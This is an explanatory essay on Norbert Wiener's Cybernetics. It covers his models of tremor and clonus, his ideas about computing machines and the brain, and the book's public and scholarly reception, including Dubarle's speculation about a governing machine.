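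Wiener's explanation of the second patient has needed more correction. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, asked 11 patients and 11 people of similar age to follow a target by bending the elbow. The target's motion combined 15 waves, so nobody could predict it. The patients corrected their errors about as strongly as the others, but later. In the best-fitting models, patients responded to their own movement after a delay of 141 to 183 milliseconds, while the healthy group responded without delay, presumably because a healthy brain predicts where the arm will be.

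Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, studied free arm movements in virtual reality. Their patients' feedback was slower than normal (144 milliseconds against 123) and about a quarter weaker. Raising the feedback to normal strength in a simulation made tracking slightly worse, so the weakness may protect against instability.

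Neither study found the excessive feedback that Wiener proposed. His broader idea of an unstable loop fits the evidence better, because a late correction can cause oscillation, just as an overly strong one can. *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control* makes the same point. However, the tremor is often irregular. *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* attributes the irregular kind to faulty prediction and the regular kinds to a different mechanism, so a hunting steering engine is only a rough model of the tremor.

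### The cat experiment

In Mexico in the summer of 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth tried to predict numerically the behavior of clonus, a tremor of rhythmic contractions set off by suddenly stretching a muscle. They removed a cat's higher brain function under ether and later cut its spinal cord. In many cases they also gave strychnine to strengthen the reflexes. They detached one end of a thigh muscle, fixed it to a lever under known tension, and loaded the muscle until a tap set off clonus. They recorded the muscle's contractions and electrical activity.

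The frequency depended mostly on the loop from muscle to spinal cord and back, and less on the load than they had expected. They measured how single pulses passed through each part of this loop, then used the engineers' method for analysing hunting to predict a frequency of 13.9 oscillations a second. The observed frequencies ranged from 7 to 30 but were generally between about 12 and 17.

Wiener called the agreement excellent under the circumstances, but a range that wide would have fit many predictions. The calculation also worked only if Wiener and his colleagues took the logarithm of the number of nerve impulses, which they justified partly by the shape of the clonus itself. Wiener was cautious about publishing the work. He wrote that they had worked too briefly and under too much pressure, and that the repeat experiments of 1947 might refute their results.

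The experiment gave a preliminary result, and the mechanism of clonus is still in dispute. *Clinical Understanding of Spasticity* gives the usual account for the ankle, in which stretching the calf excites the spinal cord, the calf contracts and relaxes, and the relaxation stretches it again. Some recordings show activity only in the calf muscles, which fits this account. Others show the opposing muscle active at the same time, which suggests a rhythm generator in the spinal cord. *Diagnostic Nerve Block to Guide Botulinum Neurotoxin Type A Injection for Clonus* (2024) still describes the question as open.

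The book's method of reasoning has lasted better. *Characteristics of Rest and Postural Tremors in Parkinson's Disease* adds about 100 milliseconds for muscle contraction to 30 for nerve conduction and gets an expected tremor frequency of 7.7 cycles a second, roughly the middle of the range for the slight tremor that healthy people have.

### Five requirements for a computing machine

Chapter V compares the brain with a computer. Wiener's idea of a computer dated from his 1940 memorandum to Vannevar Bush, which proposed a machine for solving partial differential equations. These equations describe quantities that vary over space as well as time, such as the heat in a metal plate. The machine would scan the plate point by point, as television scans a picture. A grid of 100 by 100 points has 10,000 values to recalculate at every moment, so the machine had to be very fast and accurate. Wiener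 therefore set five requirements. The machine should be digital, because Bush's differential analyzer worked by measurement, and its small errors would build up over so many operations. It should use electronic tubes, which switch faster than gears or mechanical relays, and binary, which would probably need less apparatus than decimal. It should make the necessary logical decisions itself, because a human operator would slow it down. Its memory should be ready for new data as soon as the old was erased.

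Computer designers adopted all five ideas, but not necessarily from Wiener. He wrote that they were in the spirit of the time and only hoped that his memorandum had helped to spread them.

The book also argues for binary. Wiener assumes that marking a scale with n distinguishable positions requires about n − 1 units, since the last position follows from the others. Recording one of 64 possibilities then requires 63 units with a single scale, 14 with two scales of eight positions, 9 with three scales of four, and 6 with six scales of two. The conclusion depends on that assumption. If a scale requires n units instead, binary and base four both require 12, and base three requires slightly fewer units on average.

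### Switches and nerve cells

Binary arithmetic turns calculation into yes-or-no choices. When a machine adds two binary digits, the first digit of the answer is 1 only if both are 1, and the second is 1 only if they differ. Switches can follow such rules, and Wiener thought that nerve cells could too. A neuron either fires or stays at rest, and it fires when enough of the cells connected to it have fired within a short time. A neuron that needs two active inputs works as "and", while one that needs a single active input works as "or". An inhibitory connection, which prevents firing, can supply "not".

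Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had worked out the logic of such networks in 1943. Pitts then knew little about electronics, and Wiener showed him that vacuum tubes could be used to build the same circuits. According to *Letting the Brain Speak for Itself* (Werner, 2011), McCulloch and Pitts proved mathematically that networks of these simplified neurons can in principle carry out any computation, given suitable connections. The claim that a brain works this way is an analogy, and Wiener admitted that it probably oversimplified, since connections might differ in strength, their position on the cell might matter, and chemicals in the blood might slowly change a cell's threshold.

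Later research made the all-or-none signal look less like a binary digit. Werner and a colleague found in 1965 that the number of impulses in a touch nerve could distinguish eight strengths of pressure, or three bits of information. Each impulse is all or none, but the nerve represents a quantity by its rate of firing. By 1968 other researchers had listed 15 features of a train of impulses that might carry a message. Werner argues that because the experimenter chooses both the stimuli and the way of measuring the response, a match between them doesn't prove that the brain uses that code. He objects to the whole idea of the brain as an information processor, which many neuroscientists still find useful.

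Wiener distinguished a calculating brain from an ordinary physical engine, writing that "information is information, not matter or energy." Computers of the 1940s used kilowatts of power, most of it to heat their tubes, but the energy had almost no bearing on what they calculated.

### Memory and learning

Wiener distinguished temporary from permanent memory. During a calculation, a machine can store information by sending impulses round a closed circuit and renewing them before they blur. F. C. Williams at Manchester had kept thousands of binary choices in such a store for several hours. Wiener suggested that the brain holds the immediate present in the same way. He favoured explaining permanent memory by lasting changes in how easily signals cross the synapses, the junctions between neurons. He also guessed that these changes mostly make synapses harder to cross, so that learning gradually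 uses up the capacity to learn.

Some of these conjectures have held up better than others. Changes at synapses are now central to theories of long-term memory. The gloomier guess was wrong, since experiments from the 1970s onwards showed that activity can strengthen synapses as well as weaken them, and adult brains also form new synapses. Sustained activity accompanies some short-term memory, though not necessarily as a pulse going round a ring.

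Wiener's account of learning started from Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at the sight of an object that had always come with food. He proposed a signal called affective tone, which runs from "pain" to "pleasure". A rise in affective tone lowers the thresholds of whatever processes are active at that moment, making them more likely to recur, while a fall raises those thresholds. The signal has no particular recipient, so a chemical might carry it more efficiently than nerves could. Wiener compared this to evacuating a mine by releasing a foul-smelling gas into the air supply, which is quicker than telephoning everyone. A machine could adjust its thresholds in a similar way by changing the voltages that control its tubes.

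Wiener insisted that he was describing how learning could work, not how it does, but his scheme has held up well. Dopamine cells send reward signals to wide areas of the brain, and these signals affect which connections change, although they track the difference between expected and actual reward more closely than pleasure.

### How to recognise a square

In Chapter VI, Wiener asks how people recognise a square at any size or angle. They do it partly by moving their eyes, head and body until the object is in a standard position. The eye also emphasises outlines. Its receptors respond less and less to an even patch of colour, but at an edge, small eye movements keep changing the light that reaches them. This helps explain why a few lines can make a good portrait.

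Wiener used the mathematical idea of a group to handle the remaining differences in size and angle. A group is a set of changes, such as all rotations, in which any two changes made in succession equal another in the set and every change can be undone. A machine can apply a closely spaced sample of these changes to a figure and compare each result with a stored square. With 10 sizes and 18 angles, it makes 180 comparisons and reports a match if any result is close enough.

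The alternative is to average a measurement over the whole group. Suppose a card has 3, 1, 0 and 2 dots in its corners, going clockwise, and the measurement is the number of dots at top left. The average over the four quarter-turns is 1.5, whichever way up the card starts. But every card with six dots gives 1.5, so a useful machine would need several measurements. Both methods are mathematically sound, but they show only that a machine could recognise shapes this way, not that a brain does.

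McCulloch met the same problem when designing a machine that would let blind people read print by ear. A column of photocells passes along the line, and each cell sounds its own note when it meets black. With three cells, a capital F gives a long high note, a shorter middle one and a brief low one. Larger type would reach different cells and change the chord, so McCulloch added banks of switches that connected the cells to the notes at several magnifications. In the first design, the user chose the magnification by hand.

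When the anatomist Gerhardt von Bonin saw the wiring diagram, he asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that deals with sight. McCulloch and Pitts developed this into a theory in which the cortex scans through different sizes of a figure. Wiener estimated that one sweep would take about a tenth of a second, which is also the period of the alpha rhythm, an electrical wave strongest when a person is awake with closed eyes. He suspected that the alpha rhythm was the sweep.

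Wiener's scanning circuit was a conjecture based on a resemblance between two diagrams and a coincidence of timing, and nobody has confirmed it. Researchers now more often associate the alpha rhythm with the suppression of visual activity, though some still investigate whether perception rises and falls with it. Wiener's emphasis on outlines fits the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who from 1959 found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles.

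Wiener also estimated how well hearing could replace sight. He took the visual cortex to have about 100 times the area of the auditory cortex, so sound might carry 1% of the normal flow of visual information. Because an image has both height and width, that would mean a tenth of normal sharpness in each direction, which is poor sight but not blindness. The estimate assumes that equal areas of cortex handle equal amounts of information, which he had not shown.

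### Mental illness as a fault in traffic

Wiener begins chapter VII by saying that he is neither a psychiatrist nor a psychopathologist. He says he is not tracing any particular illness to a particular fault in the brain's computing, and warns that readers who draw such conclusions do so at their own risk.

Wiener first asks how a brain made of unreliable parts avoids serious blunders. Computer engineers could have two mechanisms do every step and stop the machine when they disagreed, or have three do it and accept the majority answer. Suppose each mechanism independently makes one error in a million steps. One mechanism alone would make about 1,000 errors in a billion steps, but two out of three would fail together only about three times in a trillion steps. This calculation applies to machines, but Wiener thought it likely that the brain also sends important messages by several routes,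 and neuroscientists have since found much evidence that groups of neurons share such work.

Doctors could not identify the brain of a person with schizophrenia after death, although they expected every mental disorder to leave visible damage. Wiener compared such a brain to an empty computer, which doesn't show what it was calculating. The living brain, in his comparison, is like a computer in the middle of a run, with all its stored information, much of which is lost at death. He therefore proposed that such disorders are fundamentally diseases of memory. In severe anxiety, a circulating worry might take over more and more neurons until too few remain for ordinary thought, and then become fixed in permanent memory.

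Wiener compared sleep, shock treatment and lobotomy (an operation that cuts or removes part of the frontal lobes) to the steps an operator takes when a machine is stuck in a loop. The operator clears the machine, then shakes it or gives it an electrical jolt, and finally disconnects a part. Wiener disliked lobotomy, and remarked that if it was popular because it made patients easier to look after, killing them would make it easier still. He thought psychoanalysis might reach the permanent memories that shock treatment left intact.

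The book's comparison between machines and mental illness was an analogy, without data from patients. Brain scans have since shown average differences between people with and without schizophrenia, so physical structure matters more than the comparison suggests, although a scan can't diagnose an individual. Lobotomy declined after effective drugs appeared in the 1950s. Doctors still use electric shock treatment for severe depression, but its success doesn't show that it works by clearing a circulating memory.

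Wiener's other model was an overloaded telephone exchange. If a call passes through five stages and each succeeds 98% of the time, 90% of calls get through. At 95% per stage the figure is 77%, and at 87% it is 50%. He concluded that a brain with long chains of neurons could work well up to some limit and then collapse suddenly. The formula gives only a steep decline. A sudden collapse would require failures to create more traffic, as they do when callers keep redialling.

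He also argued that large brains are especially vulnerable. If a brain doubles in length, width and height but its cells and fibres stay the same size, it has room for eight times as many cells but only four times as many long-distance fibres, so each fibre has to carry twice the traffic. He used this to explain why forcing left-handed children to write with the right hand might make them stutter. He believed that signals would then have to cross repeatedly between the two halves of the brain, and that the direct connections were too few to be of much use. He was wrong about these connections. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his colleagues tested patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection to treat epilepsy, and found that one half of the brain often could not report what the other had seen.

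## Why did a technical book reach the public, and what did its readers say?

A reader who skipped the mathematics could still follow most of the introduction and nearly all of chapter VIII, which are the most political parts of the book. In the introduction, Wiener warned that machines would soon compete with people for routine mental work. In chapter VIII, he asked what holds a society together and why large societies hold together so badly.

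### Machines as competitors

The computers of the 1940s took in and gave out numbers. Wiener pointed out that a computer could also take readings from thermometers or photoelectric cells and send its results to motors. Gauges could then send back readings of what the motors had done, which would give the machine the sense of movement that the first patient in chapter IV had lost. He thought building a factory with no workers on its assembly line would take only the kind of engineering effort that had gone into wartime radar.

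Wiener likened such machines to slaves. They would do unpleasant work without the cruelty of slavery, but anyone who competed with them would have to accept a slave's terms. If a steam shovel does the work of 100 labourers and costs as much as ten, a labourer can match its price only by taking a tenth of his wage, which he can't live on. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm in this way, and Wiener expected the second to devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their value, as skilled carpenters had, but people of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would buy.

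The argument works for any single job that a machine does more cheaply. It is weaker for the labour market as a whole, because displaced workers can move to other jobs, including new ones. Wiener simply asked his readers to take the second revolution "as accomplished", with no such jobs left. In a review of Ronald Kline's 2015 history, *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, Stephan writes that huge automated factories did arrive, but more slowly than Wiener forecast and without equally huge bursts of unemployment.

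Wiener's remedy was a society based on values other than buying and selling, which he thought would take planning and struggle. He took his warning to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large American federation of labour unions. They listened with sympathy but could take the matter no further. He and they agreed that union officials understood wages and workplace disputes but were unprepared for questions about whether labour had a future. In August 1949 he tried again, writing to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, who answered within days.

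He was just as worried about weapons. In "A Scientist Rebels", an *Atlantic Monthly* article, he had already refused to let "irresponsible militarists" use his work, as Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* recounts. In the book he opposed suppressing the new techniques, since that would leave them to the least responsible engineers. He thought scientists could explain them to a large public and keep their own research to fields such as physiology, far from war and exploitation. Some of his friends hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the harm, but in 1947 Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

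### Bees, markets and newspapers

In Chapter VIII, Wiener considered how a beehive can act as a unit when each of its nerve cells belongs to a single bee. He reasoned that the bees must be communicating, and concluded that a community extends only as far as information passes between its members and changes what they do. He suggested measuring a group's independence by comparing the number of decisions that reach it from outside with the number it makes itself, but he didn't explain how to count decisions.

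Wiener wrote that the State "is stupider than most of its components". A group can have more or less information than its members. A body has far more than any of its cells, but a chance gathering of unsociable animals has almost none, because no animal pays attention to what the others do. Wiener thought modern states were closer to such a gathering than to a body.

He blamed this partly on the market. Wiener used the theory of games, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944, to dispute many Americans' belief that free competition steadies prices much as the body steadies its temperature. In a game where three players divide $100 by majority vote, A and B might agree to take $50 each. C then offers B $60 to change sides and keeps $40. A then offers C $50, and B is left with nothing. Some pair can always overturn the latest agreement. Wiener thought business, politics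 and war worked like this, with endless betrayals and no stable result.

The example shows that coalitions can be unstable, but many markets have too many traders for a coalition to matter much. In 1963 the economists Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, under standard assumptions, the deals that no coalition can improve on narrow to those at competitive prices as the number of traders grows. Wiener had better evidence in the record of slumps and wars, which he mentioned but didn't analyse.

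Wiener had more faith in small communities, where people must keep living with their neighbours and public opinion restrains anyone who cheats them. In a large society the rich can escape this restraint through privacy, libel law and ownership of the press. Newspapers, radio and films also have to make money, which favours whatever sells, and they attract people who want power. He considered control of communication the most important force unsettling society, because communication ought to steady it.

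### The argument with Bateson and Mead

Given these views, Bateson and Mead had reason to expect Wiener's help with social problems. He shared their sense of urgency, but the prediction theory in chapter III requires a long record made under constant conditions, and no society has one. The Bessemer process made steel cheap and changed the industry so much that production figures from before and after it practically describe two different industries. If output averaged 10 units a year before such a change and 20 after it, the overall average of 15 describes neither period. Wiener gave rubber before and after the motor car as another example. He compared a long record that spans such changes to a wide lens made of uneven glass, whose extra width does not sharpen the image.

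Wiener also thought social scientists were too close to what they studied. Astronomers can't disturb the stars, and physicists usually observe atoms in such large numbers that disturbing one hardly matters. But an anthropologist's questions can change a village's customs, and a study of the stock market can upset the market. He therefore expected social measurements to be accurate to a few decimal places at best, and would have left much of the subject to historians.

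This is a strong objection to forecasting a society the way Wiener's predictor forecast a flight path. It is weaker against other kinds of social research, since comparing a thousand households in one year doesn't require a long run of data. Wiener also applied a looser standard himself a few pages earlier, when he judged markets and newspapers without any measurements.

### The chess machine

The chapter ends with a note on whether a machine could play chess, and whether the ability to play marks an essential difference between machines and minds. A machine could easily follow the rules, and perfect play was beyond even the best human brain, so Wiener asked for a machine that would give some human players an interesting game.

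Wiener's chess machine looks two or three moves ahead and scores each resulting position on checkmates, captures, checks and so on. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply worst for the machine. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of 5 or −3, and the replies to another lead to 1 or 0. The first move is worth −3 and the second 0, so the machine plays the second. Wiener expected such a machine to beat careless players and lose to good ones, which would make it about as good as "the vast majority of the human race". Later programs searched much further ahead on the same principle, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used it to defeat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

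### How many copies?

Writers often call *Cybernetics* a bestseller without giving figures. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, dates publication to 22 October 1948 and counts at least five reprints in six months. The bookseller's history *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing* reports at least five American printings before the end of 1948. Both counts are minimums, so they can both be right. Stephan cites Kline for the best sales figure, more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949. That is about 1,500 copies a month, at $3 each, which is high for a book with a chapter on ergodic theory.

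Sales of *Cybernetics* don't show how many people read it. Kline suspects a "Hawking effect", named after Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which far more people bought than read. American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago* (1998) makes the same point with a joking exaggeration about a book "that millions bought and dozens finished".

### What the press made of it

*Scientific American* and *Newsweek* covered the book in November 1948, according to Triclot. A review in *Time*'s *Science* section followed on 27 December. It described the writing as "a curious mixture of charm and opacity" and reported that thousands of people were trying to get through the book. Most of the review was about machines. It said that even a thermostat "thinks, after a fashion", and that fully automatic factories were technologically "just around the corner".

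*Time* went further than Wiener in places. It suggested that one mechanical brain might run a whole industry and replace many of its executives, although Wiener had thought that skilled administrators might keep their jobs. It claimed that well-designed control mechanisms make no mistakes, but chapter VII discusses how engineers guard against machine errors. A passage headed "Psychotic Calculators", quoted in the bookseller's history, reported that calculating machines do go insane. Wiener had made the comparison but warned against reading too much into it. The review ended with his line about people with "nothing to sell" and left out his next sentence, which proposed a society based on other values.

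John B. Thurston, in the *Saturday Review* of 23 April 1949, found the book beautifully written and thought a layman who skipped the formulas could read it as easily as a scientist could.

The book was still attracting interest about three years after it came out, when *Time* called it a classic and reported that hard-headed businessmen now listened to Wiener. He had just been guest of honour at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management. Another *Time* feature, on computers, called him a "stormy petrel" and mentioned detractors who thought his interests ranged too widely.

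### The machine that governs

The day after the first *Time* review, *Le Monde* printed a long article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in logic. Dubarle thought the new machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. He readily accepted the comparison between the machines and the nervous system, matching circuits to neurons and relays to synapses, and called the book the birth certificate of a new science. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the article in full.

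He then asked whether a machine could govern. It might collect facts about production and markets, allow for average human psychology and estimate the likely results of each policy. Anti-aircraft predictors already worked with probabilities, and a chess machine could choose between moves. If politics is a game in von Neumann's sense, a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player. Without using force, that state could leave everyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

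Dubarle did not expect this soon, because there was too much information to handle and people change the rules of the game while they play it. He pointed to the Gallup poll's failure to predict Harry Truman's election victory the month before. He thought prediction could become stable only if most people were too unaware to react or willingly left the decisions to a few leaders. The result might be a world that kept the masses statistically happy and was "worse than hell" for anyone who saw it clearly. He advised the cyberneticists to recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher, though the Macy group already included both.

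Dubarle's doubt about prediction is close to Wiener's own objection to Bateson and Mead, but Dubarle added that a government might make people more predictable in order to govern them. Triclot points out that Dubarle's article missed the idea of a universal machine, a single computer that can do any of these jobs with the right program. Dubarle was calmer by September 1950, when he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

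### What the specialists thought

L. A. MacColl, whose textbook on servomechanisms Wiener had used in chapter IV, reviewed *Cybernetics* for the American Mathematical Society in January 1950. He praised its range of ideas, which he called a rich mine that would take a long time to exploit. Unlike readers who thought the analogies went too far, he found the arguments for applying cybernetics to psychology "very persuasive".

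MacColl's main complaint was that Wiener had no clear idea of his readers. He thought the book moved without warning from easy prose to advanced mathematics that was too closely tied to the rest for a layman to skip, and too sketchy to be much use to a mathematician. Chapter II covers measure theory, groups and ergodic theory in sixteen and a half pages, and MacColl thought only an expert in all three could gain much from it. He found chapter III close to unintelligible. His view that laymen can't skip the mathematics contradicts Thurston's advice to ignore the formulas. MacColl is right about chapters II and III, where little remains without the formulas, but Thurston's advice works well enough for the introduction and chapter VIII.

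MacColl was angriest about the proofreading, which he called "wretched". Some misprints were only irritating, but others damaged the formulas. Wiener conceded the point by correcting the misprints for the 1961 edition, but he kept the mixture of prose and mathematics. Later critics were harsher. One biographer, quoted in American Heritage, found "splendid but unrelated ideas" among the misprints and mistaken formulas.

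That remark raises the question of whether the book really unites its subjects. The physicist de Broglie (1951), in *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique*, thought it did, and wrote that cybernetics was fashionable and deserved the interest because it brought together fields that had seemed separate. Other critics outside the Soviet Union saw no true synthesis, only an appeal for biologists and sociologists to work with mathematicians and engineers. Wiener's mathematics supports de Broglie where the same equations describe a steering engine and, roughly, a reflex. But Wiener himself had warned against exaggerated expectations about applying cybernetics to society.

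### Why the word spread

According to Stephan, Kline's explanation is that the public was anxious about technology and now had a name for it in "cybernetics". The timing fits, since the book appeared three years after Hiroshima, when newspapers were beginning to describe "electronic brains". Research money also helped, as grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics did well with American foundations in the 1950s.

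In a 2017 article on Wiener's press coverage, the communications scholar Sheryl Hamilton treats him as a "visible scientist", one whose public image helped bring his subject to the public. *Time* described him as a short, bearded professor who belonged to a Sherlock Holmes club and looked like "a Quiz Kid grown into a Santa Claus". Hamilton's explanation fits with the one based on worry about machines, since a worry is easier to report when a memorable person expresses it.

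France took up cybernetics early, partly because Hermann had published the book there. According to Triclot, the first learned society for cybernetics was founded in Paris in 1950, and Dubarle was a member. But the French Communist press dismissed cybernetics as an American mystification.

Soviet writers had taken the same position. In April 1952 the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* called cybernetics a science of obscurantists, and a 1954 philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience. The tone changed in 1955, when the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Alexei Lyapunov and the computer engineer Anatoly Kitov defended it in the country's main philosophy journal. A Russian translation of the book appeared in 1958 with a careful preface by its editor, G. N. Povarov. The preface is also in the Estonian edition, Wiener's *Küberneetika* (1961). Povarov recalled that some scientists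 had seen cybernetics as a cold-war weapon against the teachings of Pavlov. He argued that automatic factories, fast computers and spacecraft needed a general theory of information, whatever people called it, and that Soviet specialists should read Wiener and judge for themselves. He still objected that Wiener was not a Marxist, and attributed the book's pessimism to Wiener's failure to see which forces could transform society.

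In 1950 Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, subtitled *Cybernetics and Society*, which was probably the book that many buyers of *Cybernetics* had wanted. He later called it the "small popular companion" to the first. It explained his ideas in everyday language and, as Technology and Society notes, expressed his dire concern about what automation would do to workers. In replying to Dubarle, he quoted the *Le Monde* article at length and argued that a governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that a small group of people would use such machines to control everyone else, or that politicians would come to treat people as mechanically as a machine would.
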